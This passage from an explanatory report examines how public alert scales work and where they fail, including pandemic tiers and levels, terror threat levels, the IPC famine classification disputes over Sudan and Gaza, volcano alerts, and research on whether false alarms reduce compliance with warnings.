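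Some other rules were even less well known. Only 29% of people in tier 2 knew that they could travel to other parts of the UK for leisure, while 51% thought they could not.

People may not bother to learn rules about things they never do, so Smith and colleagues looked separately at the 602 participants who had met friends or relatives from another household in the previous week. Of these, 51% answered all three questions about meetings correctly (63% in tier 1, 34% in tier 2 and 37% in tier 3). Yet 71% of the full sample felt confident that they understood their local guidance.

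Smith and colleagues suggest that people find a plain ban or permission easier to learn than a rule with exceptions. Tier 2 fits this explanation because its rules differed between gardens and living rooms. However, the survey compared different people living under different rules, so it can't isolate the effect of wording. An experiment could do so by giving two randomly chosen groups the same rules in different words.

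People's behavior followed the tiers more closely than their knowledge of the rules would suggest. In tier 1, 41% had gone out to meet people from another household, compared with 33% in tier 2 and 20% in tier 3. The gap between tiers 1 and 3 remained after the researchers adjusted for age, region, deprivation and other characteristics. But the tier may not explain the whole gap, because many pubs had closed in tier 3, which left fewer places to meet, and people there may have been reacting to news about local infections. The researchers also relied on self-reports and didn't ask whether the meetings were within the rules. Measuring the effect of a tier would require following similar areas before and after one of them changed level.

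The share of people who went out to work did not differ between tiers. The share who went out for a walk or exercise was lower in tier 3 (61%) than in tier 1 (70%), although every tier allowed it. This difference did not pass the study's strict test for statistical significance. If it was real, some people were treating the tier as a measure of danger and staying at home more than the rules required, which would have been bad for their health and done little to stop the virus.

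Other British surveys found similar gaps. *Knowledge of Self-Isolation Rules in the UK* used more than 78,000 responses from November 2020 to February 2022. It found that 88% of respondents knew they should "self-isolate" if they had symptoms, but only 63% knew the main rules for doing so. These rules were the same in every tier, so simpler tiers would not have closed this gap. After the government introduced new rules for Omicron in December 2021, *How has the emergence of the Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant of concern influenced worry, perceived risk and behaviour in the UK?* found that over 90% of people knew they had to wear face coverings in shops. But most got several other questions wrong, usually because they thought the rules were stricter than they were.

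The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, reached a similar view in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that complex regulations, local restrictions and differences between the four nations made it hard for people to know which rules applied to them. The inquiry also found that governments had blurred the line between advice and law, which undermined trust and sometimes made it practically impossible for the police to enforce the rules. The very simple message "Stay At Home" was effective at getting people to comply in the first lockdown, but it risked discouraging people who needed medical help from leaving the house.

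Better public understanding would probably not have made the English tiers work. Hallett, in *Module 2 Report*, judged that they were unlikely to be effective. The inquiry found that the government had imposed weak restrictions in autumn 2020 despite warnings, and that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have made the November one shorter or unnecessary. In Scotland, by contrast, it found that strict local measures that autumn slowed the growth in cases and avoided a nationwide lockdown. Local restrictions could therefore work if they were strict enough and came early.

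Wootton-Cane's *Covid inquiry latest* reports that the inquiry recommended a public tool for looking up which restrictions apply. This would help where respondents to the English survey did worst, since people could check the rule about gardens without remembering what tier 2 meant.

### Rules that changed and rules nobody could follow

Ireland published its five levels in September 2020, each listing what people could do. The whole country reached level 5 about five weeks later. People had the rules in advance, but the government kept changing them. Participants in *Exploring barriers and facilitators of physical distancing*, an Irish interview study, were unsure how many visitors level 3 allowed and from how many households. People also had to keep track of which level applied in their county. Dublin and Donegal moved to level 3 in September and the other counties on 6 October, and nine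 days later Donegal, Cavan and Monaghan went to level 4.

Young people interviewed for *A qualitative study examining young peoples’ perceptions and adherence* connected these changes with fatigue and weaker adherence. Contradictory advice from different agencies and leaks about planned changes made both worse. The effect seems to have depended on how demanding a rule was. Participants said they regularly wore masks and washed their hands but were less consistent about harder measures such as self-isolation. The interviews can't show how common these views were, but they suggest why someone who knew the rules might stop following them.

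In South Africa, many people could not have followed the rules even if they understood them. One official told Rohan and colleagues that social distancing was "not relevant" to six people living in a tin shack. The same official recalled a rule about open-toed shoes that had no basis in outbreak science. Rules like that made the sensible ones less credible. However, South Africa was the only one of the eight jurisdictions with formal ways for communities to give feedback, including focus groups and a hotline. In the Philippines, an official thought that giving people basic supplies during lockdown had made them more trusting and more willing to comply.

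### Why did New Zealand's levels work?

New Zealand's alert levels have the best reputation of the six scales. The country's Royal Commission on the pandemic called them a "world-leading and innovative communication and policy tool" in the first part of its findings (RNZ, 2024). One explanation is that each level was a list of rules that people could read in advance. The official page, reproduced in New Zealand Government (2020), had a short risk assessment for each level, followed by the measures. Restrictions were cumulative, so level 4 included everything in levels 1 to 3.

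New Zealanders had very little time to study the list at first. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Part 5* dates the announcement of the levels to 21 March 2020 and the start of the level 4 lockdown to 25 March. A chronology in ANZSOG (2020) shows that the country entered level 2 on the day of the announcement, so people had no notice of level 2 and four days' notice of level 4. Publishing the levels in advance probably helped more in August, when the virus reappeared in Auckland and people had already lived through every level.

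A list of rules can't be the whole explanation, because the English tiers and the Irish and South African levels were also lists of rules. New Zealand's clearer advantage over England was that one number covered both the danger and the rules, so people did not have to reconcile two alert levels.

New Zealand also had very few cases, with a peak of 89 a day on 2 April 2020, according to ANZSOG. The first lockdown lasted seven weeks, and on 8 June the country moved to level 1, which had no restrictions except at the border. With so few cases, most people then spent much of the next year with hardly any rules to remember. The English survey, by contrast, took place during a rapidly growing epidemic, with three sets of rules in force at once. The alert levels were partly responsible for New Zealand's low numbers, since lockdowns helped to eliminate the virus, but closed borders and early action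 also contributed.

Trust was also linked to compliance. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* found that only 8.1% of its New Zealand sample were unsure about following all the health ministry's guidelines or unwilling to do so. The share was 2.8% among people who voted for Labour, the governing party, and 11.6% among those who voted for National, the main opposition. Among National voters, the odds of compliance were 9.9 times as high for those most satisfied with the government as for those least satisfied. If 70% of the least satisfied complied, for example, that ratio would put compliance among the most satisfied at about 96%. The association with trust in science was slightly weaker. People may have become more satisfied because the lockdown was working, but these associations suggest that a government with less public support would have got less compliance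 with the same rules.

The government kept the same four alert levels after conditions changed, which provides a rough test of the system. In August 2021 the more contagious Delta variant reached Auckland. Most of the country left lockdown after three weeks, but Auckland's lockdown continued for months and did not eliminate the virus. The Spinoff's *Covid-19 Royal Commission releases first report* (2024) describes how public support eroded and reports the commission's finding that the government had no "plan b". Shepparton News reports that Chris Hipkins, who had been the COVID-19 minister, later admitted, "We lost the room in Auckland". The levels, which had worked well when cases were few and trust was high, worked much less well in Auckland after cases rose and trust fell.

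The purpose of Auckland's lockdown had also changed by mid-October 2021. In 2020 level 4 was meant to eliminate the virus, but the lockdown's aim was now to protect vulnerable people while more of the population got vaccinated. Ministers were reluctant to announce that elimination was over because they expected a bad public reaction. According to *Covid-19 Inquiry finds government’s response slow, but balanced* (Hunt, 2026), the commission's second report, published in March 2026, found that decisions about alert levels did not clearly reflect the change. People could still look up the rules they had to follow, but the list of rules did not include their purpose.

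The commission disagreed with some of the criticism. Its first report judged the length of the Auckland lockdown justified because it gave Māori and Pacific communities more time to get vaccinated. The report also noted that Victoria and New South Wales in Australia had ended their lockdowns at lower vaccination rates without an associated rise in cases. The second report, *Whītiki Aotearoa* (Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned, 2026), concludes that the country did well overall but was too slow to adapt its settings to later variants. A summary by the health minister, Simeon Brown, *COVID-19 Inquiry released* (Beehive, 2026), emphasizes that Auckland stayed in lockdown longer than officials had advised. Brown's party was in opposition during the lockdown, so he had an obvious reason to choose that finding.

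New Zealand never solved the problem of how much detail to put into a level. In 2020 the government briefly put Auckland at "level 2.5", which confused the public and businesses and outraged some people. An official told Rohan and colleagues that the government should perhaps have accepted that a place is at either 2 or 3. But simple levels had a credibility problem too, because people began to ask why outdoor events had the same restrictions as indoor ones when the virus spreads much less easily outside. Public health experts writing for PHCC, a public health communication center, wanted the levels to include masks in risky settings, better ventilation and more gradations, so that the government could stop small outbreaks without a lockdown. They were probably right about the virus, but more detailed rules may be harder to follow. In England, people in tier 2 had the most trouble with the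 rules on meeting others, which were different for gardens and houses.

The traffic lights that replaced the levels in December 2021 were more complicated, because many rules depended on whether a person was vaccinated. The commission found that the government never adequately explained the change of strategy behind them. No part of the country was ever at green before ministers dropped the system in September 2022.

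## Who should set the level, politicians or technical bodies?

In October 2020 Irish ministers chose COVID-19 level 3 when their health advisers had recommended level 5. Each level was a set of rules, but people also read it as a measure of danger. The ministers' choice can therefore fairly be described both as overruling doctors on how dangerous the epidemic was and as making a decision about pubs and jobs that doctors had no mandate to make.

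Bodies that run alert scales have divided the work in several ways.

| Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|
| A minister or cabinet | US terror colors, New Zealand's COVID-19 levels, England's tiers |
| Officials | Britain's terrorism threat level, the UK COVID-19 alert level |
| One official, on scientists' advice | WHO emergencies |
| Scientists or other specialists | US Drought Monitor, US volcano alerts, Doomsday Clock |
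| A government-led group, with outside experts reviewing the top level | The international famine scale |

The case for politicians is strongest when a level requires closures. In a lockdown, some people lose their businesses to protect others, and epidemiology can't determine how to weigh the two. Ministers can also consider harms outside the specialists' field, and voters can remove ministers from office. In the cost-loss rule, specialists are best at estimating the probability p, but the cost C and the loss L depend partly on whose losses count.

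Politicians may also have a stake in the value of p. A government that would be embarrassed by a famine wants a low estimate, while a president whom voters trust on security may benefit from a high one. Having a technical body set the level is supposed to protect the estimate from both pressures.

### Did terror alerts help the president?

The design of the American color system invited suspicion. According to Shapiro and Cohen, the council that was supposed to tailor the alert levels included the president and vice president, and George W. Bush was running for reelection in 2004.

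Robb Willer, then a graduate student in sociology at Cornell, tested whether terror warnings raised President Bush's approval ratings. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004), he used time-series regressions to compare Gallup's approval ratings with the government warnings that the Washington Post reported between 1 February 2001 and 9 May 2004. The New York Sun's *Election Desk* reports that approval rose by nearly three points on average after a warning. Willer also found higher approval of Bush's handling of the economy, even though a terror warning gives people no good reason to change their view of it.

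The study covers more than the color-coded alert levels, since it starts a year before they existed and includes only five nationwide orange alerts. Warnings also tended to come at moments when people rally to a president anyway, such as the invasion of Iraq. Willer controlled for the start of the war and a few other large events, but could not have controlled for all of them.

Later checks reached different conclusions. Davis and Silver used two national surveys and a series of Michigan surveys from late 2001 to mid-June 2004, and found that orange alerts made people more concerned about another attack but had no effect on presidential approval. Whitaker's *Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals* covers the two and a half years after September 11. He found that warnings were associated with lower approval, which he interprets as a sign that officials timed them strategically. If officials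 did issue warnings when approval was weak, a simple comparison could understate how much the warnings raised it. But there were so few warnings that the pattern could be a coincidence.

Mother Jones (2006) reports research on television coverage of threats, in which approval of Bush's handling of terrorism rose from 50% in June 2004 to 57% a month later, after coverage of his comments on terrorism increased. Other news from Iraq and the campaign could also have affected his approval. In experiments, which avoid this problem, Merolla and Zechmeister found that people blamed Bush less for policy failures, including faulty intelligence, under conditions of heightened terrorist threat (Vanderbilt University, 2009). The effect of a real alert may be larger or smaller. Warnings plausibly gave Bush a small, brief advantage, but the evidence is mixed.

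None of these studies can show why officials raised the level. The most direct testimony comes from the 2009 memoir of Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security. A new video of Osama bin Laden appeared four days before the 2004 election. Ridge wrote that Attorney General John Ashcroft and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld urged him to raise the level, that nobody in his own department thought the intelligence justified it, and that he wondered whether politics was the reason. The level did not change. Spokesmen for Ashcroft and Rumsfeld rejected the suggestion, and Frances Townsend, Bush's homeland security adviser, denied that politics had played any part in the discussion. Ridge then said he had not meant to accuse anyone. His account is therefore evidence of a disagreement and of his private suspicion, but not of a level raised for political reasons.

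The suspicion of political motives still did damage. In an August 2004 poll cited by Shapiro and Cohen, 38% of likely voters believed the alerts might be used for political reasons. That same month, the department had raised the level for financial firms on unusually specific information, so one of its best-founded alerts reached an already doubtful public. John Kerry, Bush's opponent, promised to abolish the system. Officials who had acted honestly could not prove it, because there were no published criteria for an orange alert.

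### Two British levels

In Britain, analysts at the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre set the terrorism threat level independently of ministers, although the Home Secretary often announces a change. Security officials separately decide how guards and police should respond.

American officials never lowered their level below yellow, but British analysts lowered theirs in May 2005. On 7 July suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Parliament's intelligence committee later judged the reduction reasonable on the information available. A minister who had made the same decision would probably have faced calls to resign, and would have had good reason never to lower the level again. Giving analysts control didn't stop them from lowering the level before an attack, but it made an honest reduction less risky for the person who ordered it. The drawback is that the public has to trust the analysts'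 judgment, because the intelligence is secret.

The UK COVID-19 level copied part of this arrangement. The Joint Biosecurity Centre analyzed the data and recommended a level, and the chief medical officers of the four nations decided whether to accept it. On 19 June 2020, for example, they accepted its recommendation to move from 4 to 3. Ministers kept control of the restrictions and had begun to relax them in England on 13 May, while the level was still 4.

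The medical officers' assessment was therefore protected from ministers, but ministers could also ignore it. Boris Johnson had promised that the level would determine the rules, so whenever the rules departed from it, either he seemed to have broken his promise or the level seemed meaningless. Separating the assessment of danger from the choice of response works only if the government tells people that the two are separate.

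### The famine scale

Famine is a harder test of technical control, because the government that supplies the data may be fighting the war that caused the hunger. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC, unrelated to the climate panel, the IPCC) has five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. According to Reuters' *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024), the IPC is independent, Western countries pay for it, and 19 major aid groups and intergovernmental bodies oversee its work.

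Phase 5 has two forms. A household is in "catastrophe" when its members have an extreme lack of food and have exhausted their ways of coping. An area is in "famine" only when it crosses three thresholds, which IPC (2025) and Dawn set out:

- At least 20% of people face an extreme lack of food.
- About one child in three is acutely malnourished. The exact figure is 30% of children aged six months to five years, measured by weight for height.
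- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease.

In a district of 500,000 people, the last threshold means 100 deaths a day. By then it is too late for many people whom earlier aid could have saved, so the IPC calls for an urgent response from phase 3, according to Reuters' *A Fatal Delay*. Analysts may classify "famine with reasonable evidence" if they have good evidence for two of the thresholds and can reasonably infer the third.

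In each country, a technical working group of aid organizations, UN agencies and ministries does the initial analysis. The national government usually leads the group. If the group or one of its partners finds a famine, the IPC activates the Famine Review Committee, which has up to six outside experts. A review typically takes two to three weeks, according to the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET, 2024). The committee sends its conclusions to the working group, the IPC's steering committee and the government.

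Government leadership gives the analysts access to ministries, survey teams and roads, but it also lets a government delay or distort the result. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former head of US disaster assistance, told Reuters that the process "gives a veto to any belligerent party that does not want a famine declared". Reuters also found that Houthi rebels in Yemen had taken over the research process and exaggerated a food crisis to attract more aid.

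### Ethiopia and Sudan

In July 2021 the IPC's analysis of Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, put 353,000 people in phase 5, and the committee found a risk of famine, according to a World Peace Foundation table (2024). The IPC classified these people's households as in catastrophe but did not classify the area as in famine. Reuters reports that the Ethiopian government still disliked the finding and stopped working with the IPC.

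Sudan's government tried to obstruct famine findings in several ways. In mid-2024, more than 15 months into the civil war, the committee concluded that there was famine in parts of North Darfur, including the Zamzam camp for displaced people, according to ReliefWeb's *Famine in Sudan*. The government denied it, and a Reuters investigation found that officials had delayed the Zamzam determination by months and tried to invalidate a survey. In October the government temporarily stopped the working group's analysis. When the group resumed, it did not acknowledge famine, and the committee said the group had left out key malnutrition data, according to Reuters' *Global hunger monitor says famine in war-torn Sudan is spreading*.

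On 23 December, the day before the next report, Sudan suspended its participation in the IPC. In its letter, the government complained of "unreliable reports that undermine Sudan's sovereignty and dignity". It said that the IPC lacked recent data on malnutrition and crops, that the harvest had been good, and that analysts could not collect reliable information in territory held by the Rapid Support Forces, the army's opponent. According to JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* (2024), the foreign ministry added that the IPC should have consulted a government team before publishing.

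The point about rebel territory was fair, since the fighting had disrupted data collection on both sides. But a good national harvest is weak evidence about a besieged camp that food can't reach, and the government was partly responsible for the data gaps it complained about. The IPC still published its analysis, which found famine in five areas. Sudan could slow the analysis and withdraw from it, but couldn't stop a committee outside the country from reaching a conclusion.

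Since then the IPC has used a weaker instrument, the alert, which lets analysts warn of a worsening situation before they have the data for a classification. It issued one for Sudan in February, stating that an alert neither classifies areas nor estimates how many people are affected (IPC, 2026). A full analysis followed in May, with nearly 19.5 million people in phase 3 or worse (World Food Programme, *Risk of Famine persists*, 2026). On 12 October the IPC issued another alert, for parts of Darfur and Kordofan, where drought had added to the effects of the war (allAfrica, *IPC Sudan Food Insecurity and Malnutrition Alert*, 2026).

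### Gaza

The committee reviewed Gaza five times between December 2023 and August 2025, more often than any other crisis. In March 2024 it projected an imminent famine in the north. In May, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2024), it declined to uphold a FEWS NET analysis of the same area. In June it found a risk of famine across the territory.

The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations*, published on 22 August 2025, found famine "with reasonable evidence" in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. The analysis team had proposed "at least" phase 4 and could not reach a conclusion on deaths. The committee thought conditions in North Gaza were similar or worse but left it unclassified because there was too little evidence.

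Israel asked the IPC to retract the finding. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the Israeli military agency that coordinates aid to Gaza, set out Israel's objections at length in *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025).

The most technical objection concerns how to measure malnutrition. Nobody had a representative survey of children's weight and height, so the committee used the circumference of the upper arm, for which the IPC's threshold is 15% of children below 12.5 centimeters. The two measures don't identify the same children. If weight for height finds r times as many malnourished children as arm circumference does, the arm threshold that matches 30% is

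30% / r.

The committee took the ratio r to be 1.9, based on nine surveys in the Middle East. This gives a threshold of about 16%, close to the standard 15%. Israel argued that the same data imply a ratio of about 1.3, which gives a threshold of 23%. An area with 18% would exceed the committee's threshold but not Israel's.

Israeli officials also said, wrongly, that the IPC had changed its rules. Alex de Waal, a famine specialist, told the BBC that using arm measurements was standard practice (Thomas, *Israel's claim IPC changed methodology is false, famine expert says*). The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) adds that the committee had applied the 15% threshold in Gaza since March 2024, and that in four of the five reviews it did not find phase 5 for malnutrition. This record is hard to reconcile with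 Israel's claim that the committee was determined to declare a famine. The dispute over the ratio is more legitimate. The committee acknowledges that the result varies somewhat with how the ratio is calculated, and says it also considered food supplies, water and disease.

Israel next objected to the sample, much of which came from clinics and feeding programs. It said that the full July figures gave 12.2%, below even the lower threshold. The committee replied that screening programs mostly look for new cases and leave out children already in treatment, so they probably miss some of the malnutrition. It accepted that sick children might also be more likely to come for screening, but judged that the total was still an underestimate. A proper survey could have settled this, and aid organizations had planned one during the ceasefire of early 2025, but the fighting resumed before they could carry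 it out.

The committee handled disclosure badly. According to the Israeli report, the committee acknowledged on 30 August that it had based its charts on a later dataset than the one in its annex. It says that the database changes almost daily and that the differences did not affect the result. It could have avoided the argument by publishing the data it had used.

The evidence on deaths was the weakest part of the finding. Israel calculated that a famine would have caused 100 to 200 deaths a day from malnutrition, and the Gaza health ministry's figures were far lower. The committee had no direct evidence of more deaths. It argued that the ministry counted only people who died in a health facility or whose bodies reached one, and it inferred from malnutrition rates and living conditions that the true number had passed the threshold. The label "with reasonable evidence" allows this kind of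 inference, but few news reports could have conveyed how it differs from direct evidence.

Israel also accused some committee members of publicly supporting attacks on Israel and on shipping. The committee did not address this accusation in its December statement. Critics were able to raise the issue because the committee publishes its members' names and affiliations, which the WHO did not do in 2009.

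By then a ceasefire had been in force since October, and more food was arriving. The IPC announced that no part of Gaza was still in famine, though more than 100,000 people remained in catastrophe, according to Reporter.gr's *Ενδείξεις υποχώρησης του λιμού στη Γάζα*. COGAT rejected that report too. In July 2026 the IPC reported further improvement but expected 1.4 million people to be in phase 3 or worse by the end of the year. COGAT again alleged bias and said nobody had contacted it before publication, according to i24NEWS's *COGAT rejects IPC report, cites food and aid gains in Gaza*.

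The committee argues that if a projection prompts governments to let in more aid and no famine follows, the projection was effective, not inaccurate. That is right in principle, since the warning is meant to prevent famine. But it lets the committee count either outcome as a success, so projections are a poor way to judge its accuracy. A better check is whether the committee lowers its warnings when conditions improve. In Gaza, it accepted that the famine had ended. In Somalia, the IPC warned in September 2026 of a new risk of famine, and two months later IPC's *Somalia* (2026) reported that the risk in the Baidoa area was receding.

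### Scientists weigh consequences too

Scientists who set alert levels may consider more than the science. The geographer Carina Fearnley interviewed staff at the US Geological Survey's five volcano observatories between 2007 and 2009. Scientists there assign the alert levels themselves, and the levels are supposed to describe what the volcano is doing. Fearnley found that the data were often hard to interpret, and that before changing a level, scientists also considered the social and economic risks of doing so.

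In 1982 the U.S. Geological Survey issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard near Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort in California. No eruption followed, and residents blamed the scientists for lost business and falling property prices. A scientist who remembers this may wait for slightly stronger evidence before raising the next alert.

That may be sensible, because the scientists know which towns are at risk and how people there react. But they are judging C and L without being asked to, and they publish the result as a statement about the volcano. A mayor who receives the alert may then weigh C and L a second time. Moving the decision from a minister to an observatory therefore changes who makes the judgment, and may make it harder to see.

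### What independence requires

Published criteria give critics something definite to dispute. Israel and the committee could argue over whether a ratio was 1.3 or 1.9, but nobody could have had a similar argument about an orange alert. Honest officials can also point to the criteria when accused of acting for political reasons.

Names should be public for the same reason, although this can expose people to pressure or danger. Ranchers telephone the people who write the Drought Monitor, and an analyst in a war zone may face much worse. In Myanmar, the IPC removed an assessment from its website because it feared for its researchers' safety. It makes sense to name the people who decide while protecting those who collect the data.

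Control of data probably matters more than formal authority. Sudan's government could not overrule the Famine Review Committee, but it could delay surveys and leave figures out of the analysis. A government can keep the level down by keeping analysts out, so a technical body needs some source of information that the government can't shut off, such as satellite images, telephone surveys or aid workers' records. It also needs permission to publish a provisional warning when data are missing.

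Funders can also apply pressure. In December 2024 the American ambassador to Israel criticized the population figures behind a FEWS NET warning of famine in northern Gaza. FEWS NET withdrew the warning after its only funder, the US Agency for International Development, asked it to. The ambassador may have been right about the figures, but a request from an only funder is difficult to treat as ordinary peer review. A month later a freeze on US foreign aid took the network offline for several months. Having several donors reduces this risk, but the IPC's donors are mostly Western, which makes it easier for a government elsewhere to call its findings foreign interference.

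The body that assesses the danger should not also choose the response. The IPC partly follows this rule. It says it doesn't formally declare famines and only provides the analysis that lets governments and others do so. But in its August 2025 report on Gaza, the committee also urged governments to "exert maximum pressure to achieve a ceasefire". Its members had a serious reason, since they did not think enough aid could arrive while the fighting continued. But publishing that demand with the classification made it easier for Israel to describe the classification as political.

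## Do false or long-lasting alarms make people stop listening?

Suppose a danger has a 2% chance of occurring in any year. A detector catches 90% of real cases, but it also goes off by mistake in 10% of quiet years. Over 1,000 years the danger occurs in 20, and the detector catches 18 of them. In the 980 quiet years it goes off 98 times. Of its 116 alarms, 98 are false, or about 84%. As a formula,

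share of alarms that are false = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp],

where p is the yearly chance of the danger (0.02), d is the share of real cases the detector catches (0.9) and f is the share of quiet years in which it goes off (0.1).

Most of the alarms are false because quiet years far outnumber dangerous ones. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to give false alarms in fewer than 2% of quiet years while catching 90% of real cases. Unless its designers find better evidence, they can reduce false alarms only by raising the threshold, which means missing more real cases. Suppose a higher threshold cut false alarms to 2% of quiet years but caught only 60% of real cases. Over 1,000 years, the detector would then give about 20 false alarms instead of 98, but miss eight real cases instead of two.

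An alarm that is usually false can still be worth obeying. In this example, an alarm raises the chance of the danger from 2% to about 16%, which is enough to justify low-cost precautions under the cost-loss rule. But people who live with the detector hear an alarm only about once every nine years, and there is a 43% chance that the first five are all false. After 40 years of false alarms, many would understandably conclude that the detector doesn't work.

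### Electric shocks and road salt

In a 1971 laboratory experiment, Hess and the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made 96 people wait six minutes for an electric shock they couldn't avoid. Half of them also did a second stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. Their heart rates suggested that the end of the task relaxed them, so they feared the shock less than the others did. This experiment included no false alarms, but Breznitz later studied them in a series of experiments that began with a simple threat and gradually added protective actions and other tasks. Fear is only part of the problem, though, since a calm person may still take shelter.

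*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested decisions directly. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company on 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt them on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most participants received computer advice based on one of four thresholds. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the numbers for each threshold. The last column is calculated from those numbers, given that 18 of the 60 nights were freezing.

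| Advice to salt when the chance of freezing reached | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Share false | Freezing nights missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

Among the 354 participants whose results LeClerc analyzed, those who received the most false alarms generally made the worst decisions. But for people who received only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no statistically significant effect on their decisions, trust or how closely they followed the advice. At 40%, they followed it less, perhaps because the computer was missing most freezing nights.

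The experiment therefore found a limited cry-wolf effect. But it compared only systems that were wrong between 53% and 68% of the time, so it can't show what would happen if an agency cut its share of false alarms from 90% to 20%.

Other laboratory results are mixed. In the driving experiments reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored warning sounds whether the system was fairly reliable or not. Some earlier simulator studies reviewed in the article found that drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, while others found no difference. One found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

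### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 onward in parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after controlling for factors such as tornado strength and warning length. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) puts the increase at 29% to 40%, citing Simmons and Sutter's work.

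Casualty records can't show whether people ignored the warnings, and places with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the statistics don't capture. Trainor and colleagues therefore telephoned 804 people within a month of severe weather in their area, asked what they had done, and compared the answers with official records for each county.

People had a poor idea of how often warnings were false. Almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although the official ratio was over 50% in most of the counties. The official ratio predicted whether people took any protective action, but their own estimates did not. For every ten percentage points the ratio rose, the odds that a person acted fell by about 18%. If 70% of people acted in one county, about 66% would act in a similar county with a ratio ten points higher. The exact size of the effect is uncertain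 because, on average, only 11% of the people the researchers tried to reach took part.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States online in 2016. On average, respondents estimated that 39% of warnings were false alarms, while the true share in their counties was about 87%. Their estimates were unrelated to the true share, which did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, possibly because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions.

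In the same survey, people reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger. About 44% expected to be more critical of the next warning, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen to it and follow directions. People's predictions about themselves are often wrong.

Trainor and colleagues' respondents had fresher memories, while Lim and colleagues had a larger sample. Together with the casualty records, the two studies suggest that false alarms have a real but moderate effect. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) describes the effect more confidently, stating that early action becomes less likely over time for hazards with many false alarms.

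In both laboratory and field studies, people tolerated many false alarms, but the studies differ in how well people knew the error rate. Participants in the road-salt game saw the temperature after every decision, so they could learn how often the advice was wrong. The National Weather Service doesn't tell the public when a tornado warning proves false, and people who sheltered in a basement may never find out. This could explain why residents' estimates of the error rate were so inaccurate.

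American forecasters have nonetheless tried to reduce false alarms. They raised their threshold for tornado warnings and accepted that they would miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that the change had merit. Reducing false alarms also saves people time, even if everyone keeps obeying warnings. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, when the warnings covered whole counties.

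### Probabilities and reasons

In the road-salt experiment, telling people the probability of freezing worked better than changing the threshold. With advice at the 20% threshold, participants' decisions had an average expected cost of $1,050 a night, compared with $991 for those who also saw the probability. Following the advice every time would have cost $920, so showing the probability closed nearly half the gap. Participants who saw it also followed the advice more closely. Their trust was somewhat higher, at 2.8 on a six-point scale compared with 2.4, but the difference in trust could be due to chance.

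In an earlier version of the game, LeClerc gave some participants a general explanation of how the computer produced its advice and told them that following it would pay off in the long run, but they made no better use of the advice than the others. On average, participants in that experiment followed the advice for only three nights before giving up on it.

One drawback of giving people probabilities is that they may not act on rare dangers. When the chance of freezing was between about 17% and 23%, salting was still the better choice, but people who saw the probability salted less than people who saw only a temperature forecast, apparently because one in five sounded too low to bother with. An alarm from the detector described earlier would mean a chance of 16%, so people might dismiss it. LeClerc suggests comparing the risk with its usual level. "Eight times the normal risk" sounds more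 urgent than "16%", but he warns that in medicine such comparisons can make people too cautious.

Explaining a particular false alarm may help more than explaining the system. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% of respondents described a reasonable forecast that had not come true, and 35% described a warning issued without good cause. An agency that explains why it raised an alarm could lead more people to see it as a reasonable forecast. In this survey, though, how people defined a false alarm didn't predict whether they took protective action.

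People also have to believe the explanation. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents of an incoming missile, and 38 minutes passed before the all-clear. According to UCI News, a study of Twitter posts found that anxiety persisted after officials posted corrections, and that some people didn't know whether to believe the corrections.

*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* (2026) argues that people lose confidence fastest when they take a volcano alert as a yes-or-no prediction, and recommends presenting it as a sign of raised risk. A month without an eruption would then not prove the alert wrong, which would protect the agency's credibility but also make its mistakes harder to identify. The article also points out that a missed eruption can damage trust more than a false alarm does. A Caribbean evacuation in 1976 came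 to be seen as justified even though no major eruption followed, while the failures to warn at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019 brought lasting criticism.

### Dangers that last for years

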